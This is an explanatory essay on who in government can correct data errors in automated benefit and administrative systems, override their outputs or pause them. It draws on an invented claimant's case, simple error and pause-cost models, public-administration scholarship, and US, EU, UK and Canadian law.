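# Public authority over automated systems: who can correct records, override outputs and pause deployment

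## Three powers and the errors each can fix

Governments use automated systems to decide who receives unemployment benefit, how much a family gets for its children, who owes a traffic fine and who is investigated for fraud. An automated system is software that makes an official decision about a person or produces an output that officials use to make one. Most apply fixed rules to databases. A minority use machine learning, in which a program derives its own scoring rule from past cases. Both kinds make mistakes that the people affected can rarely fix alone, so someone in government needs the authority and the practical means to act.

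Public authority over automated systems takes three main forms. Correction authority is the legal and technical power to change a wrong record, not just to receive complaints about it. An override is a decision by a frontline official, such as a caseworker, assessor, clerk or contractor, to depart from the system's output in one case. A pause is an order that stops a system, or one of its functions, for everyone until it meets stated conditions. The three powers often belong to different people in different agencies, and one is a poor substitute for another.

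### The path of one decision

*Automated Administrative Chain Decisions & Legal Protection* (van Eck, 2019), a study of Dutch child benefit and income tax, divides an automated decision into five steps: collecting information, applying programmed rules, issuing the decision, handling the person's objections, and passing the result to other agencies.

Ana, an invented claimant, has a bakery job that ends on 31 March, and she applies for unemployment benefit in April. Her old employer has already sent its payroll data to the tax authority, whose record gives her last day as 30 June. The tax authority is the source agency here, meaning the public body that holds the original of a record which others copy or query. The benefit agency copies the date overnight and feeds it to a rule that bars anyone with a job from claiming. (A learned model could instead turn the date into a risk score.) The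 output is a refusal, and the letter may well go out before any official has looked at it. Ana can ask for review, meaning that the agency or a tribunal reconsiders the decision at her request. Meanwhile, the housing office has copied the refusal from the benefit agency and also turned down her rent support.

Britain runs a chain of this sort every month for Universal Credit, its main means-tested benefit. *Real Time Information*, staff guidance from the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), describes how employers' payroll reports pass from the tax authority to a DWP database. The date and amount the employer reported then determine the claimant's earnings for the month. The Low Incomes Tax Reform Group, which explains tax and benefit rules to the public, gives an example in *Universal credit and employee pay*: if an employer reports a 16 June payment before nine that evening, DWP has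 the figure the same day. This is convenient for most claimants, but a wrong figure reaches DWP just as quickly.

In the two Dutch agencies that van Eck studied, computers alone decided 77% of child benefit applications and 90% of income tax returns. The software set the rest aside as hard cases, but tax officials reviewed only some of the returns set aside, which they chose mostly by fraud risk.

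### What happens when a power is missing

Suppose first that a payroll clerk mistyped Ana's date. The rule is sound but the record is wrong, so the remedy is to correct the record at its source. If nobody she can reach has the authority to do that, a caseworker may still accept her dismissal letter and pay her for April. But in May the program will read the same date and refuse her again, and the housing office will still have the old refusal on file.

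Something close to this happens in Britain. The Child Poverty Action Group (CPAG), a charity, drafts template letters for welfare advisers, including one for claimants with a wrong payroll report (CPAG, 2025). The regulations allow officials to depart from such a report, and the letter challenges their refusal to do so. A later template (CPAG, 2026) is for claimants whose award DWP has cut again after accepting at least once that the payroll figure was wrong in the same circumstances. These templates show that advisers meet the problems often enough to prepare for them, but not how often they occur.

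A correction must reach every body that received the wrong record and every decision based on it, as well as the original record. The technology can make this difficult. Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens (2020), in *Automated Discretion*, report that officials could not delete some decisions from the Dutch systems once they had entered them as codes; they could only attach a note that the entry was inaccurate. Under Dutch law, a decision that a court quashes counts as never having existed, yet van Eck found that its effects further down the chain could persist after the judgment. Widlak and Peeters (2020), in *Administrative errors and the burden of correction and consequence*, point out that citizens bear both the effort of getting the error corrected and its consequences in the meantime, such as lost access to a benefit.

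Caseworkers need the power to override outputs even where records can be corrected. If the tax authority agrees to change Ana's date but takes six weeks, she goes without income in the meantime, because a caseworker who has her dismissal letter still cannot override the refusal. The caseworker could escalate the case to someone with more authority, but this helps only if that person can act.

Correcting records cannot help when the records are accurate but the rule does not fit the person's situation. Suppose all of Ana's records are accurate, including the date of 30 June. Her contract does run until then because of a notice period, but the bakery went bankrupt in March and stopped paying her. The rule is based on the assumption that people with jobs have wages, which is false in her case. Only an official who can override the output can get her paid. Rules with many conditions, applied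 to people with complicated lives, should produce more of these cases. Consistent with this, *Complexity, errors, and administrative burdens*, a study of US unemployment insurance, finds that automation improved accuracy in simpler programmes and could increase errors in more complex ones.

Now suppose that the clerk made no mistake and left the field blank, but the tax authority's import program fills every blank with the last day of the current quarter. Thousands of other people have wrong dates for the same reason as Ana. Officials can correct her record and override her refusal, but the program will still create new false dates every night. Someone needs to pause the automatic refusals until the system passes a resumption test, which sets the conditions for letting it run again. Here, the test might require a repaired import program and a list of everyone it had affected. The accountable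 official has the power to order this pause. This is the named senior person who answers for the system and can order staff to change or stop it.

A fault in a learned model, or in the legal basis of the whole scheme, can also lead to a pause. Robodebt, an Australian debt-recovery scheme, wrongly demanded repayments from more than half a million benefit recipients, according to Kersing's *The Digital Welfare State* (2026). Australian officials have since paused part of another automated system, which penalises jobseekers.

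### Why review leaves most errors standing

A good appeals process does not make the other powers unnecessary, because it corrects only errors that people appeal. In a hypothetical agency, a system issues 100,000 decisions a month and 2% of them are wrong, which makes 2,000 errors. If 5% of the people affected by those errors seek review, reviewers see 100 errors. Even if they correct all 100, 1,900 errors remain.

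More generally, with $N$ decisions, an error rate $e$, a share $r$ of affected people who seek review and a share $s$ of those who succeed, the errors left over are

$$N \times e \times (1 - r s).$$

Improving the quality of review, $s$, cannot reduce the errors in this example, because the example already assumes perfect review. Raising the share of people who seek review from 5% to 20% still leaves 1,600 errors. To halve the total, half of the people affected would have to notice the mistake, object and win.

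$r$ is likely to be low because people may not know that a decision is wrong, and sometimes they do not yet have a decision to challenge. The law reform charity JUSTICE explains in *Reforming Benefits Decision-Making* (2021) that when new payroll data changes a Universal Credit award, the change does not legally count as a decision. The claimant must dispute the earnings figure and ask for a decision before review can begin. JUSTICE also found disputes that did not progress because they were not in the "correct" format.

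Suppose instead that one faulty rule produces 1,500 of the 2,000 errors. Repairing the rule would prevent 1,500 errors a month, and review could correct that many only if three quarters of everyone affected sought it and won. If people affected by that rule object as often as others do, about 75 of the 100 successful reviews will trace back to it, which is strong evidence of a shared cause. A tribunal that settles cases one by one may never connect those 75, so the evidence is useful only if someone collects the results and takes them to an official who can order a pause.

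Pausing the whole system for a month would also hold up 98,000 correct decisions, many of them payments to people who need the money. If the 2,000 errors were scattered typing mistakes with no common source, a pause would delay everyone and fix very little. This is a good reason for being able to stop one function, such as automatic refusals, while payments continue.

### Where the discretion went

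Fifty years ago much of this would have looked odd, because officials decided most cases themselves. In *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980), the political scientist Michael Lipsky used the term "street-level bureaucrats" for public workers, such as teachers, police officers and welfare workers, who deal directly with citizens and have substantial discretion in how they do their work. Lipsky claimed that their daily decisions and shortcuts add up to the policy the public actually gets, whatever the legislature intended. He doubted that reformers could remove this discretion, partly because many situations are too complicated to reduce to a programme and partly because people want officials who respond to their circumstances.

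He recognised that officials could use discretion well or badly. Doctors in US veterans' hospitals, whose rules largely barred outpatient treatment, appear to have listed patients as awaiting admission and treated them anyway. In Boston, housing officials used the exceptions in a 1968 racial integration plan to keep steering favoured applicants, including elderly poor white people, towards the better projects. Anyone designing an override has to expect officials to use it in both ways.

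In *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies*, Bovens and Zouridis (2002) describe how computers changed this kind of work in the Netherlands. Officials in the student grants office once knew most of their applicants, and could give a girl less than a boy on the grounds that she could sew her own clothes. By the early 1980s they did little more than accept or reject the computer's proposal, which Bovens and Zouridis call screen-level bureaucracy. After a new law in 1986, the computer produced and printed the decisions, and a person assessed an application only if the student formally objected. In the last stage, system-level bureaucracy, the organisation consists largely of people who design, maintain and link systems, and nobody handles routine cases.

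Dutch officials also lost the power to override traffic fines. A prosecutor could once reduce a fine if the driver proved that a road sign had been missing. Under the automated regime that began in 1990, the law no longer allowed this and the agency had no technical means of doing it. Drivers could still appeal, but few did.

On this account, the discretion moved to the people who turn statutes into code, since they must decide what a vague term means and which databases to connect. The designers of the student grants system translated the rules on travel expenses in a way that an administrative court later rejected. A misreading in the software can affect every student to whom the rule applies, whereas a caseworker's misreading harms only the people in one caseload. The software error is also harder to find. Van Eck could not obtain the decision rules for child benefit, and concluded that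 neither citizens nor judges could fully check whether the programmed rules matched the law.

Bovens and Zouridis saw gains in the change. Software decides without regard to personal details such as whether an applicant can sew, and they cite research in which the legal quality of decisions rose strongly when an expert system, a program that encodes specialist rules, supported them fully. Most of the errors in that research occurred when the system gave only partial help and officials relied on it too heavily. This is an example of automation bias, the tendency to follow a system's output even when other evidence shows that it is wrong. That tendency is a problem for any plan that relies on frontline officials to catch mistakes.

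Bovens and Zouridis limited their claim to large agencies that process thousands of similar cases, and later work suggests that this limit matters. *Automated Decision-Making and the Transformation of Bureaucratic Discretion* (Putri and Syahrina) compared 21 studies published between 2020 and 2025. Officials lost the most discretion in highly standardised fields such as employment services and kept more of it in welfare. Policing changed least, though that finding rests on a single study. Another review, *Automating street-level discretion* (Northcott, 2025), found that frontline staff resist standardisation in various ways. *Automation and discretion* (de Boer and Raaphorst, 2023) surveyed Dutch inspectors and found that automation reduced the discretion they felt they had, but that this feeling did not explain changes in how they enforced the rules.

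Frontline officials still work in welfare offices. Kersing, who studied Rotterdam's, describes contacts with claimants that revolve around gathering information, filling gaps and correcting mistakes in the city's records. Such officials are well placed to notice a date like Ana's. Authority over the system itself lies much higher up. Zouridis and colleagues note that a minister or top manager must still decide on a new application or a new link between agencies, even when engineers proposed it and understand it better.

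Different kinds of evidence on how to assign the three powers are useful for different things. Theoretical arguments give reasons for placing a power in one office or another but don't show that anyone there would use it. Statutes and policies establish what officials may or must do on paper. Administrative records can show where corrections stall and how long they take, though often only for people who complained. Experiments can test whether officials notice a bad output, but usually with artificial cases and little at stake. Records from systems in use involve real stakes but are hard to interpret, since a low override rate could mean that the outputs are good or that officials have stopped checking them. Official inquiries can reconstruct who knew about a fault and who could have stopped it, but governments tend to hold them after something has gone badly wrong, so they mostly leave out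 systems that somebody repaired in time.

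## Arguments about where authority should sit

### Many hands

Nobody decided that Ana, who had lost her job, should go without benefit. The payroll clerk, the tax authority, the programmer who wrote the rule and the housing office could each truthfully say that somebody else had a better chance to stop it. The political theorist Dennis Thompson calls this the problem of many hands. In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), he argues that because many officials contribute to a government decision in different ways, it is hard to hold any one of them morally responsible for it.

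Thompson rejects the two usual approaches, blaming whoever is at the top or blaming the organisation as a whole. Ana's minister has probably never heard of the program that imports payroll data, and the department cannot repair it unless a particular person there does so. Thompson prefers to ask whether each official's action, or failure to act, helped cause the outcome, and whether that official acted freely and knew enough to have done otherwise.

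Thompson's test is about blame, but it also helps in deciding where to put authority. An official who cannot change a record, or cannot learn that it is wrong, has a good excuse for not correcting it. If every official in the chain has a good excuse, the agency has placed its powers badly. In *Responsibility for Failures of Government* (2014), Thompson adds that the problem of many hands makes failures harder to investigate and correct, which is a more practical concern here than blame. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives an example from India, where a ration shop that relied on Aadhaar, the national biometric identity system, denied someone food and no identifiable person was effectively responsible.

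The attorney Arthur Sidney argues, in FedScoop's *Just having a 'human in the loop' is not AI governance*, that somebody must have the power to suspend a system and must accept responsibility when it fails. He is right, but that official also needs the complaint figures, the appeal results and a colleague who can read the code. Merely naming an official can bring back the fiction that Thompson objected to, in which one person answers for everything and knows about very little of it.

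### Blame without control

When many people share responsibility for an automated system, there may be nobody to blame for a failure. The opposite problem is that the wrong person can be blamed. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The operator nearest to the failure takes the blame despite having had little control over the system, and this protects the system's reputation.

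A caseworker might have four minutes for each refusal. Her screen shows "not eligible: employed" with no source for the employment date, and she clicks to confirm. When the refusals turn out to be wrong, the log has her name on every one. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, warn that giving people responsibility but no agency to prevent harm creates an illusion of human control. They distinguish real-time oversight (correcting or halting a single output) from systemic oversight (redesigning or retraining the system) and compliance oversight (enforcing laws and contracts). The caseworker takes part only in real-time oversight, so if the program that imports the employment data is faulty, someone elsewhere has to fix it.

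*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) reports a stricter account by Sterz and colleagues, who argue that an overseer is effective only if four conditions all hold: causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. Ana's caseworker might not meet them, and a training course would fix at most some of the problems. If the software has no override button, she lacks causal power. If it has one but hides where the date came from, she lacks epistemic access, the knowledge needed to judge the output. By the eightieth file of the day, she may no longer have the self-control to check properly. If her manager counts overrides as mistakes, she may also lack fitting intentions, because she has a reason not to want to check.

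American due process requires the government to give people notice and a chance to be heard before it takes certain things away from them. In "Technological Due Process" (2008), the law professor Danielle Citron argued that automation weakens both protections, because agencies often cannot explain in the notice how the computer reached its result, and hearing officers tend to presume that the computer is right. She wanted agencies to keep an audit trail of the rules and data behind each decision, and hearing officers to explain in detail any reliance on a system's output. Those reforms would help people who appeal more than the many who don't. Citron also objected that programmers change policy when they turn it into code, without the public process that a new rule would need.

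### Green's case against relying on human oversight

The policy scholar Ben Green thinks that governments have widely made people responsible for algorithms without giving them control over them. His paper *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) surveys 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms. Some restrict decisions that a computer makes alone. Others let the computer advise as long as an official remains free to disagree. The most demanding require "meaningful" human input, which usually means that the official understands the system and has real authority to overrule it.

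Green finds two flaws in these policies. The first is that people cannot do what the policies ask. On his reading of the research, people follow bad advice, reject good advice and are poor at telling the two apart. An agency also often buys a system because it expects better decisions than its staff make, yet relies on the same staff to catch the system's mistakes.

The second flaw, which follows from the first, is that a policy intended to protect the public can make a bad system easier to introduce. If the presence of a person counts as a safeguard, an agency can justify adopting a system with serious faults by pointing to the caseworker. The vendor can say that its product only gives advice, and the agency can say that an official made the decision. When people are harmed, frontline staff take the blame, as in Elish's account.

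Green would replace human oversight with what he calls institutional oversight, which has two stages. First, the agency must justify in writing why an algorithm suits the decision at all and provide evidence that any human oversight it proposes will work, running experiments if no such evidence exists. The justification then goes to democratic review, and the agency cannot use the system until it is approved. In Ana's case, the benefit agency might have to give caseworkers files containing some planted false dates and count how many they caught. If they caught few, the agency could not cite caseworker review as a safeguard. This would move the burden of proof to the agency, whereas at present critics mostly have to show harm after a system is already running.

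One reply is that Green has shown how oversight fails under bad conditions, which agencies can change. The legal scholars Laux and Ruschemeier argue that automation bias is caused by a system's design and the context of its use, which the European Union's AI Act does not adequately address. If they are right, smaller caseloads and better screens might do more than warning staff about the bias. Green could accept this and still ask for evidence that the changes had worked, which seems fair.

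Engstrom (2024), in *The Automated State*, disagrees more fundamentally with critics of government automation. He expects automation to produce as many successes as failures, because it can both cause and cure error and bias. A procedure that delays every new system therefore delays the good ones too. He also worries that added procedure can paralyse agencies that already avoid risk, and that well-funded groups exploit it more readily than poor ones. It is also hard to define which systems need approval. A narrow definition misses the crude programs governments have used for decades, and a broad one covers almost everything a modern government does. This is a problem for Green's proposal, because the rule that refused Ana only compares two dates, and a legislature seems unlikely to hold hearings about it.

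Haim (2024), in *The Administrative State and Artificial Intelligence*, doubts that outsiders can oversee agencies' automated systems well. Legislators cannot predict which safeguards will work, judges see cases only sporadically, and agencies' own quality measures have often improved accuracy where lawsuits and reform statutes failed. This is a stronger objection to Green's second stage than to his first. But relying on internal measures leaves agencies to evaluate their own work, and Haim lists misaligned incentives among the obstacles to internal control.

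Green's argument applies most strongly to overseers who must judge whether a prediction is accurate. Noticing that a dismissal letter contradicts a date in a database is much easier and does not require understanding a model. The argument therefore gives little reason to deny caseworkers an override, though it is a strong reason not to call a system safe just because they have one. Approval before launch also cannot catch faults introduced later, such as when somebody changes the import program, so someone must still be able to stop a system that has passed every test.

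### How wide an override should be

One argument against giving officials wide power to override automated outputs is that people in the same circumstances should get the same decision, whichever official handles the case. Haim calls consistency a basic pillar of the rule of law and observes that many large decision-making bodies have been so inconsistent that their outcomes resemble roulette. Officials with broad freedom to depart from a rule may also use it to favor people they like, as Boston's housing officials did.

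Then there is the cost. In the hypothetical agency with 100,000 decisions a month, ten minutes of human attention to each would take more than 100 full-time officials. They could easily make things worse. Suppose that they override half of the 2,000 wrong outputs, which fixes 1,000 errors, but also override 2% of the 98,000 right ones. That creates 1,960 new errors, and the agency finishes the month with 2,960 instead of 2,000. If $e$ is the system's error rate, $d$ the share of wrong outputs that officials put right and $m$ the share of right outputs that they spoil, overrides reduce the number of errors only when

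$$e \times d > (1-e) \times m.$$

With these figures, officials can improve on the system only if they change no more than about 1% of its correct outputs to wrong ones. Improving on it becomes harder as the system becomes more accurate.

The case for override is that a caseworker may know relevant facts that the system does not record. Suppose two claimants have contracts that run until 30 June. One still receives wages, and the other is Ana in the version of her story where the bakery went bankrupt. The program has the same information about both, so it refuses both. The decisions look consistent, but they treat unlike cases alike. Even a better model could not correct this unless somebody told it about the bankruptcy, which a caseworker holding the bankruptcy notice already knows about.

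These arguments conflict less if an override depends on evidence. An official might override the output only when she can identify a fact that the system lacks or has wrong, and she would record that fact. She could do this alone in the claimant's favour, but a harsher decision would need a second official. Written reasons allow a manager to spot favouritism, and if forty caseworkers all write "employer bankrupt", the agency learns which question to add to the form. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* suggests limiting human approval to some decisions. Approving every decision is the strongest control but turns into rubber-stamping when volumes are high, so an agency might reserve human approval for cases involving large sums or vulnerable people and monitor the rest for exceptions.

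Cohen, Edwards and colleagues (2026), a group of legal scholars led from Georgetown University, would give frontline staff less power than this. Their May concept paper, *Legitimacy and Accountability in the Information-Era Administrative State*, proposes trained representatives who would guide applicants through the process and flag troubling cases to a team that checks the system, but could not alter a decision. The scholars want agencies to look for patterns of error instead of patching individual cases. This makes sense as a way of finding faults in software, but it leaves Ana without money for April while the team investigates.

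### Who should correct the record

The tax authority is the natural place to correct Ana's date because it is the source agency. It can ask the bakery what happened, and the agencies that copy its data will pick up the new date. If the benefit agency changed only its own copy, the next import could overwrite the change. But the tax authority has little motive to act quickly, since it loses nothing while Ana waits. Her date may not affect her tax, so her complaint waits behind those from people whose tax bills are wrong.

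A central correction office would care more about correcting records, since that would be its whole job. Ana would have one address to write to instead of three. The office could trace every body that had copied the date, and it would probably be the first to notice that thousands of complaints mentioned 30 June. But it would know less than the tax authority about how payroll data goes wrong and would have to ask it for the evidence. If the office could only receive and forward complaints, it would just add another step. If it could write to every government database, it would be an attractive target for hackers and any minister with a grudge, and its own mistakes would spread as fast as everyone else's. Cohen and colleagues limit a different office using least privilege, a computer security principle that gives people only the access their task requires. The same principle suggests that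 a central office should not edit the records itself.

Dividing the work between a central office and the source agency looks better than giving all of it to either one. The central office would take the complaint, set a deadline, order the source agency to reach a decision, and then check that any correction reached every copy of the record. The source agency would weigh the evidence and edit the original. If it missed the deadline, a flag on the disputed entry would bar other agencies from using it against the complainant until the dispute was settled. Without a default like this, the source agency would lose nothing by missing the deadline. This argument deserves only moderate confidence because it rests on incentives, not on a comparison of working offices.

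### When a pause is worth its cost

An official who suspects a fault seldom knows that there is one and has to act on a probability. Let $p$ be the chance that the system is wrong, $n$ the number of decisions it makes in a week, $H$ the harm from each wrong decision and $C$ the weekly cost of pausing. The official should pause if

$$p \times n \times H > C.$$

The left side is the expected harm from leaving the system on for another week. Suppose a system decides 50 claims a week, a wrong decision does $2,000 of harm, and deciding the claims by hand costs $10,000 a week. If the system is faulty, a week of its decisions does $100,000 of harm, so pausing is worthwhile once $p$ passes 0.10, which is far short of proof.

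Now suppose the official counts only a fifth of the harm, or $400 a case, because claimants bear the harm while the $10,000 comes out of her own budget. She will wait until $p$ reaches 0.50.

Because evidence arrives in pieces, one official can reach her threshold weeks after the other. Suppose both start at $p = 0.05$ and then see a tribunal ruling that is five times as likely if the system is faulty as if it is sound. The odds of a fault rise from 1:19 to 5:19, which puts $p$ at about 0.21. The official who counts all of the harm pauses the system. The other needs a second, independent ruling of the same strength, which would raise $p$ to about 0.57. Each week she waits for it, claimants bear about $21,000 of expected harm so that she can avoid a pause that would have cost $10,000.

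American courts weigh similar factors when they decide how much process the government owes a person. Under *Mathews v. Eldridge*, a 1976 Supreme Court decision, they consider the private interest at stake, the risk of error and the value of extra safeguards, and the government's interest, including cost. Citron argued that this test suits automated systems badly because working out a system's logic has a high fixed cost, while the benefit builds up over many people's cases. In the pause calculation, the expected harm to Ana alone ($n = 1$) can never exceed $2,000, so nobody would spend $10,000 to stop the system for her. A pause may be worth that much when 50 people are affected.

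The model leaves out a good deal, starting with the harm from stopping a system that works. If the system is sound, pausing it makes 50 people wait for correct decisions. Put that harm at $300 each. The official should then pause only if

$$100{,}000\,p > 10{,}000 + 15{,}000\,(1-p),$$

which raises the threshold from 0.10 to about 0.22. Manual decisions contain errors as well, and these would raise it further. Harm that compounds, as when a missed payment leads to an eviction, pushes the other way, and so does pausing only one function, which lowers $C$.

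The model also assumes that a faulty system gets every decision wrong. If the suspected fault would make only one decision in five wrong, the simple threshold goes back up to 0.50, the same as for the official who ignored most of the harm. An outsider could not tell her neglect from a colleague's honest estimate of a small fault, which is a reason to make officials write down their figures when they decide not to pause.

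### Who should be able to order a pause

The responsible department knows the system best and can stop it fastest. But it also chose the system, has probably defended it in public, and would pay for a pause out of its own budget, so it is the most likely to behave like the official who counts only a fifth of the harm. An independent body has less to lose by admitting a fault, but it may have the opposite bias. If it counted all of the harm but only a fifth of the cost of pausing, it would stop the system at $p = 0.02$, delaying payments to the people waiting for them. It would also depend on the department for most of its information about $p$.

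Part of the decision to pause a system can be made in advance. Santoro (2026) argues in *Where is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI?* that reviewing outputs comes too late, because the important choices about the system's goals and data have already been made. The limits he recommends include automatic pauses when a system's results fall outside an expected range. Officials can set that range before anyone's reputation depends on it. An automatic pause would catch a sudden jump in refusals after a change to the import program, but it would miss a fault that had been there from the first day, because the expected range would have been based on faulty results.

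Cohen and colleagues propose an independent Office of Government Integrity for the United States. It could compel testimony, inspect agencies' systems and test them for weaknesses, but it could not block or change anything. Cohen and colleagues fear that an overseer with too much power could obstruct useful work or abuse its access to information. The office's staff would therefore have read-only access to other agencies' systems and no direct access to citizens' personal data, and permanent logs would record everything they did. For the worst misconduct, the office would have to alert the White House, Congress and the public immediately. In Ana's case, it could discover the faulty import program and publish the finding, but it could not stop the program from running again that night. Publicity may be enough to make a minister who fears embarrassment act, but probably not one who is willing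 to endure it.

Under the plan, agencies would do most of the repair work. They would monitor results continuously, publish their overall performance and pool appeals to look for shared causes. Expert reviewers would decide a sample of cases without seeing the system's recommendation, which removes the temptation to agree with it. Once an agency found a systematic error, it would reprocess every affected case and reverse wrongful refusals automatically. Thousands of people with false dates would then get their money whether or not they had appealed. This depends on the agency looking for the error, and the new office could not order it to stop refusing people in the meantime. A backup power would fill that gap by letting an independent body order a pause if a department had neither paused a suspect system nor published its reasons for not doing so within a fixed number of days.

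## What laws and policies provide

Most pieces of such a scheme already exist in some country's rules, though no country has combined them all. The rules differ in legal force. A statute such as the US Privacy Act binds agencies, and people can sometimes enforce it in court. A policy such as Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making binds officials, and their superiors do most of the enforcing. A bill binds nobody until a legislature passes it. These texts can show who holds a power, but not whether that person uses it.

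### Who may correct a record

In 1973 an advisory committee to the US Department of Health, Education, and Welfare published *Records, Computers and the Rights of Citizens*, a report on how computerised files might affect the people they describe. The committee wanted every organisation that kept such files to name one person immediately responsible for each system. That person would make sure the organisation followed the committee's other safeguards, and would be someone with authority whom dissatisfied citizens could turn to. An organisation that refused to correct a record would have to send the citizen's objection with the data whenever it passed the data on.

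Congress adopted many of these ideas in the Privacy Act of 1974 but made the responsible person's role much weaker. Each federal agency must publish the title and business address of the official responsible for each of its systems of records, but the Act gives someone else the final say within the agency.

If Ana's wrong date were in a US federal database, she could ask the agency to amend it. The agency would have ten working days to acknowledge her request. It would then have to correct the record "promptly" or refuse, giving its reasons and the name of the official who hears appeals. This first decision has no fixed deadline. The head of the agency, or someone the head has designated, would have 30 working days to decide an appeal, unless the head extended the time for good cause. If the first decision took 20 working days and the appeal took 30, Ana would wait ten weeks. She could then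 sue, and a federal court could consider the matter afresh and order the correction. She could also file a short statement of disagreement, which the agency would have to include whenever it later disclosed the disputed entry.

The Act also requires agencies to keep an account of most disclosures they make to outsiders, and to tell the recipients listed there about any correction or dispute. The account does not list colleagues inside the agency who use the record for their work, so this rule does not require agencies to tell them. The Act also does not require recipients to reconsider decisions they based on the old entry. Courts have generally read the right to amend as covering facts, not the official judgments that follow from them. Ana could use this right to change the date, but would need another way to change the refusal.

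Only US citizens and permanent residents have these rights. The rights cover federal records, not state records such as those for unemployment insurance. The CIA and criminal law enforcement agencies can exempt whole systems of records. Other agencies can exempt narrower categories, including some investigative files, but a person who loses a benefit because of such a file still has a right to see most of it.

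Congress added a stronger protection in the Computer Matching and Privacy Protection Act of 1988, which applies when agencies compare computerised files to check who qualifies for federal benefits or to recover payments. If a match suggests that a claimant has a job, the agency cannot stop or cut the payment, or issue a final refusal, on that basis until it has independently verified the information. It must confirm the specific facts, including whether the person actually had access to the income and when. It must also send the claimant its findings and allow time to contest them (30 days, if the programme has no period of its own).

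A rule like this would help Ana in both versions of her story. A call to the bakery would reveal the mistyped date, and asking whether she had received any wages would reveal the bankruptcy. The Act also requires the agency that supplies the data to stop doing so if it has reason to believe that the recipient is skipping these steps. This pause is unusual because the agency supplying the data imposes it on the agency making the decisions.

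The verification rule does not apply to most comparisons that use only one agency's own records, because they fall outside the Act. An agency's data integrity board, a panel of its senior officials, can also waive independent verification for some data about benefit payments if it has high confidence that the data are accurate. This exception is sensible when that confidence comes from testing, but it is dangerous to infer accuracy from few complaints.

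In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers both public agencies and companies. Article 16 gives people the right to have inaccurate data about them corrected "without undue delay", and the organisation normally has a month to respond. Article 19 requires the organisation to tell every recipient of the data about the correction, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort.

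Article 18 comes close to the flag on disputed entries suggested earlier. A person who disputes the accuracy of their data can generally make an organisation store the data without using them while it checks them. Ana could ask the tax authority to do this, and it would have to tell the benefit agency, but she might need to make a separate request to stop the benefit agency from using its own copy. Exceptions apply, including for important public interests, and national legislatures may restrict all these rights for purposes including taxation and social security. If an agency wrongly refuses a correction, the national data protection authority can order it to correct the data and notify the recipients.

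Canada's Privacy Act does more to correct copies held by other bodies. A person who has been given access to a record can ask for a correction, or for a note of a correction the institution refused to make. The person can also require the institution to notify everyone who received the record in the previous two years. If a recipient is a federal institution, it must make the correction or add the note on its own copy. This prevents one of the most likely failures in Ana's case, in which the benefit agency learns that the date was wrong but leaves it in its database.

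All of these laws provide for correcting data, but they do much less to change decisions based on that data, which may be what the person cares about most. The housing office could correct its copy of Ana's record, comply fully with any of them, and still leave its refusal of rent support in place, unless housing law gave her a way to reopen the case.

### Who may override an output

GDPR article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. For two of its three exceptions, contracts and explicit consent, the article guarantees that the person can obtain human intervention and contest the decision. Governments are more likely to use the third, which covers automation authorised by EU or national law. For this exception, the article requires "suitable measures" to protect people's rights but does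 not explicitly require human intervention. The regulation's preamble lists human intervention among the safeguards, but a preamble is a weaker basis for a claim than an article.

The EU's Court of Justice made article 22 harder to avoid in a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company. SCHUFA produced the scores and banks decided on the loans, so SCHUFA had arguably made no decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the bank draws strongly on it. By the same reasoning, a benefits agency probably could not escape the article by having an employee routinely approve the system's outputs. Britain, by contrast, has relaxed its rules. Its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 permits most solely automated decisions, provided that the person can contest them and obtain human intervention.

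Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to build them so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay aware of automation bias and "disregard, override or reverse" an output. Article 26 requires deployers, the organisations that use the systems, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. High-risk systems include those that public authorities use to decide eligibility for essential benefits.

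These articles would give Ana's caseworker some of what was missing, such as an override button and the authority to use it. But an override also needs a basis in benefits law. If that law barred anyone with a recorded job from claiming, the caseworker might have no lawful reason to use the button. The AI Act also does not cover software that only carries out rules written by people, so it would not apply to a program that compares two dates. A system of a listed type can fall outside the high-risk category if it does not materially influence decisions, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task. This exception does not apply to systems that profile people.

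The duties on high-risk systems do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, a law firm's summary of the changes, gives a new date of 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as those that assess benefit claims. The preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the delay to late technical standards and national supervisory arrangements, which had made compliance more burdensome than expected. The regulation also softens a general duty to train staff. Organisations previously had to ensure that staff who worked with AI understood it well enough, but now they have to take measures to help staff develop that understanding. The change is a loss for overseers, who need that understanding to recognise bad outputs.

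Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making is an instruction from the Treasury Board, the cabinet committee that manages the federal administration. It covers fixed-rule programs as well as machine-learning models, so it would apply to the rule that refused Ana. Before using a system, a department must complete a questionnaire that places it on one of four impact levels, ranging from brief, reversible effects to irreversible ones. Decisions may be fully automated at the two lower levels, but a human must make the final decision at the two higher levels.

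A lot therefore depends on the score. A department could in good faith put Ana's refusal at a lower level because a month without income is reversible, in the sense that the agency can pay the money later. But if she had lost her flat in the meantime, the late payment would not get it back.

The United States has no comparable statute. In *United States*, a survey of American law, Sharkey and Barrena Hyneman (2026) found no national act that defines automated administrative decisions or expressly gives public bodies a legal basis for using AI. Rules for federal agencies come mainly from executive orders and from memoranda by the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agencies' spending and management. The main one is OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), usually called M-25-21.

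OMB memorandum M-25-21 sets minimum practices for "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on rights or safety. Agencies must test such a system before using it, assess its impact, monitor it, train its operators and arrange suitable human oversight. People affected must have access to a timely human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate. These requirements protect a person mainly after the decision, and agencies can decide whether the official who first handles a case may depart from the output. The memorandum excludes systems that follow only human-defined rules, and OMB states that it creates no rights for the public.

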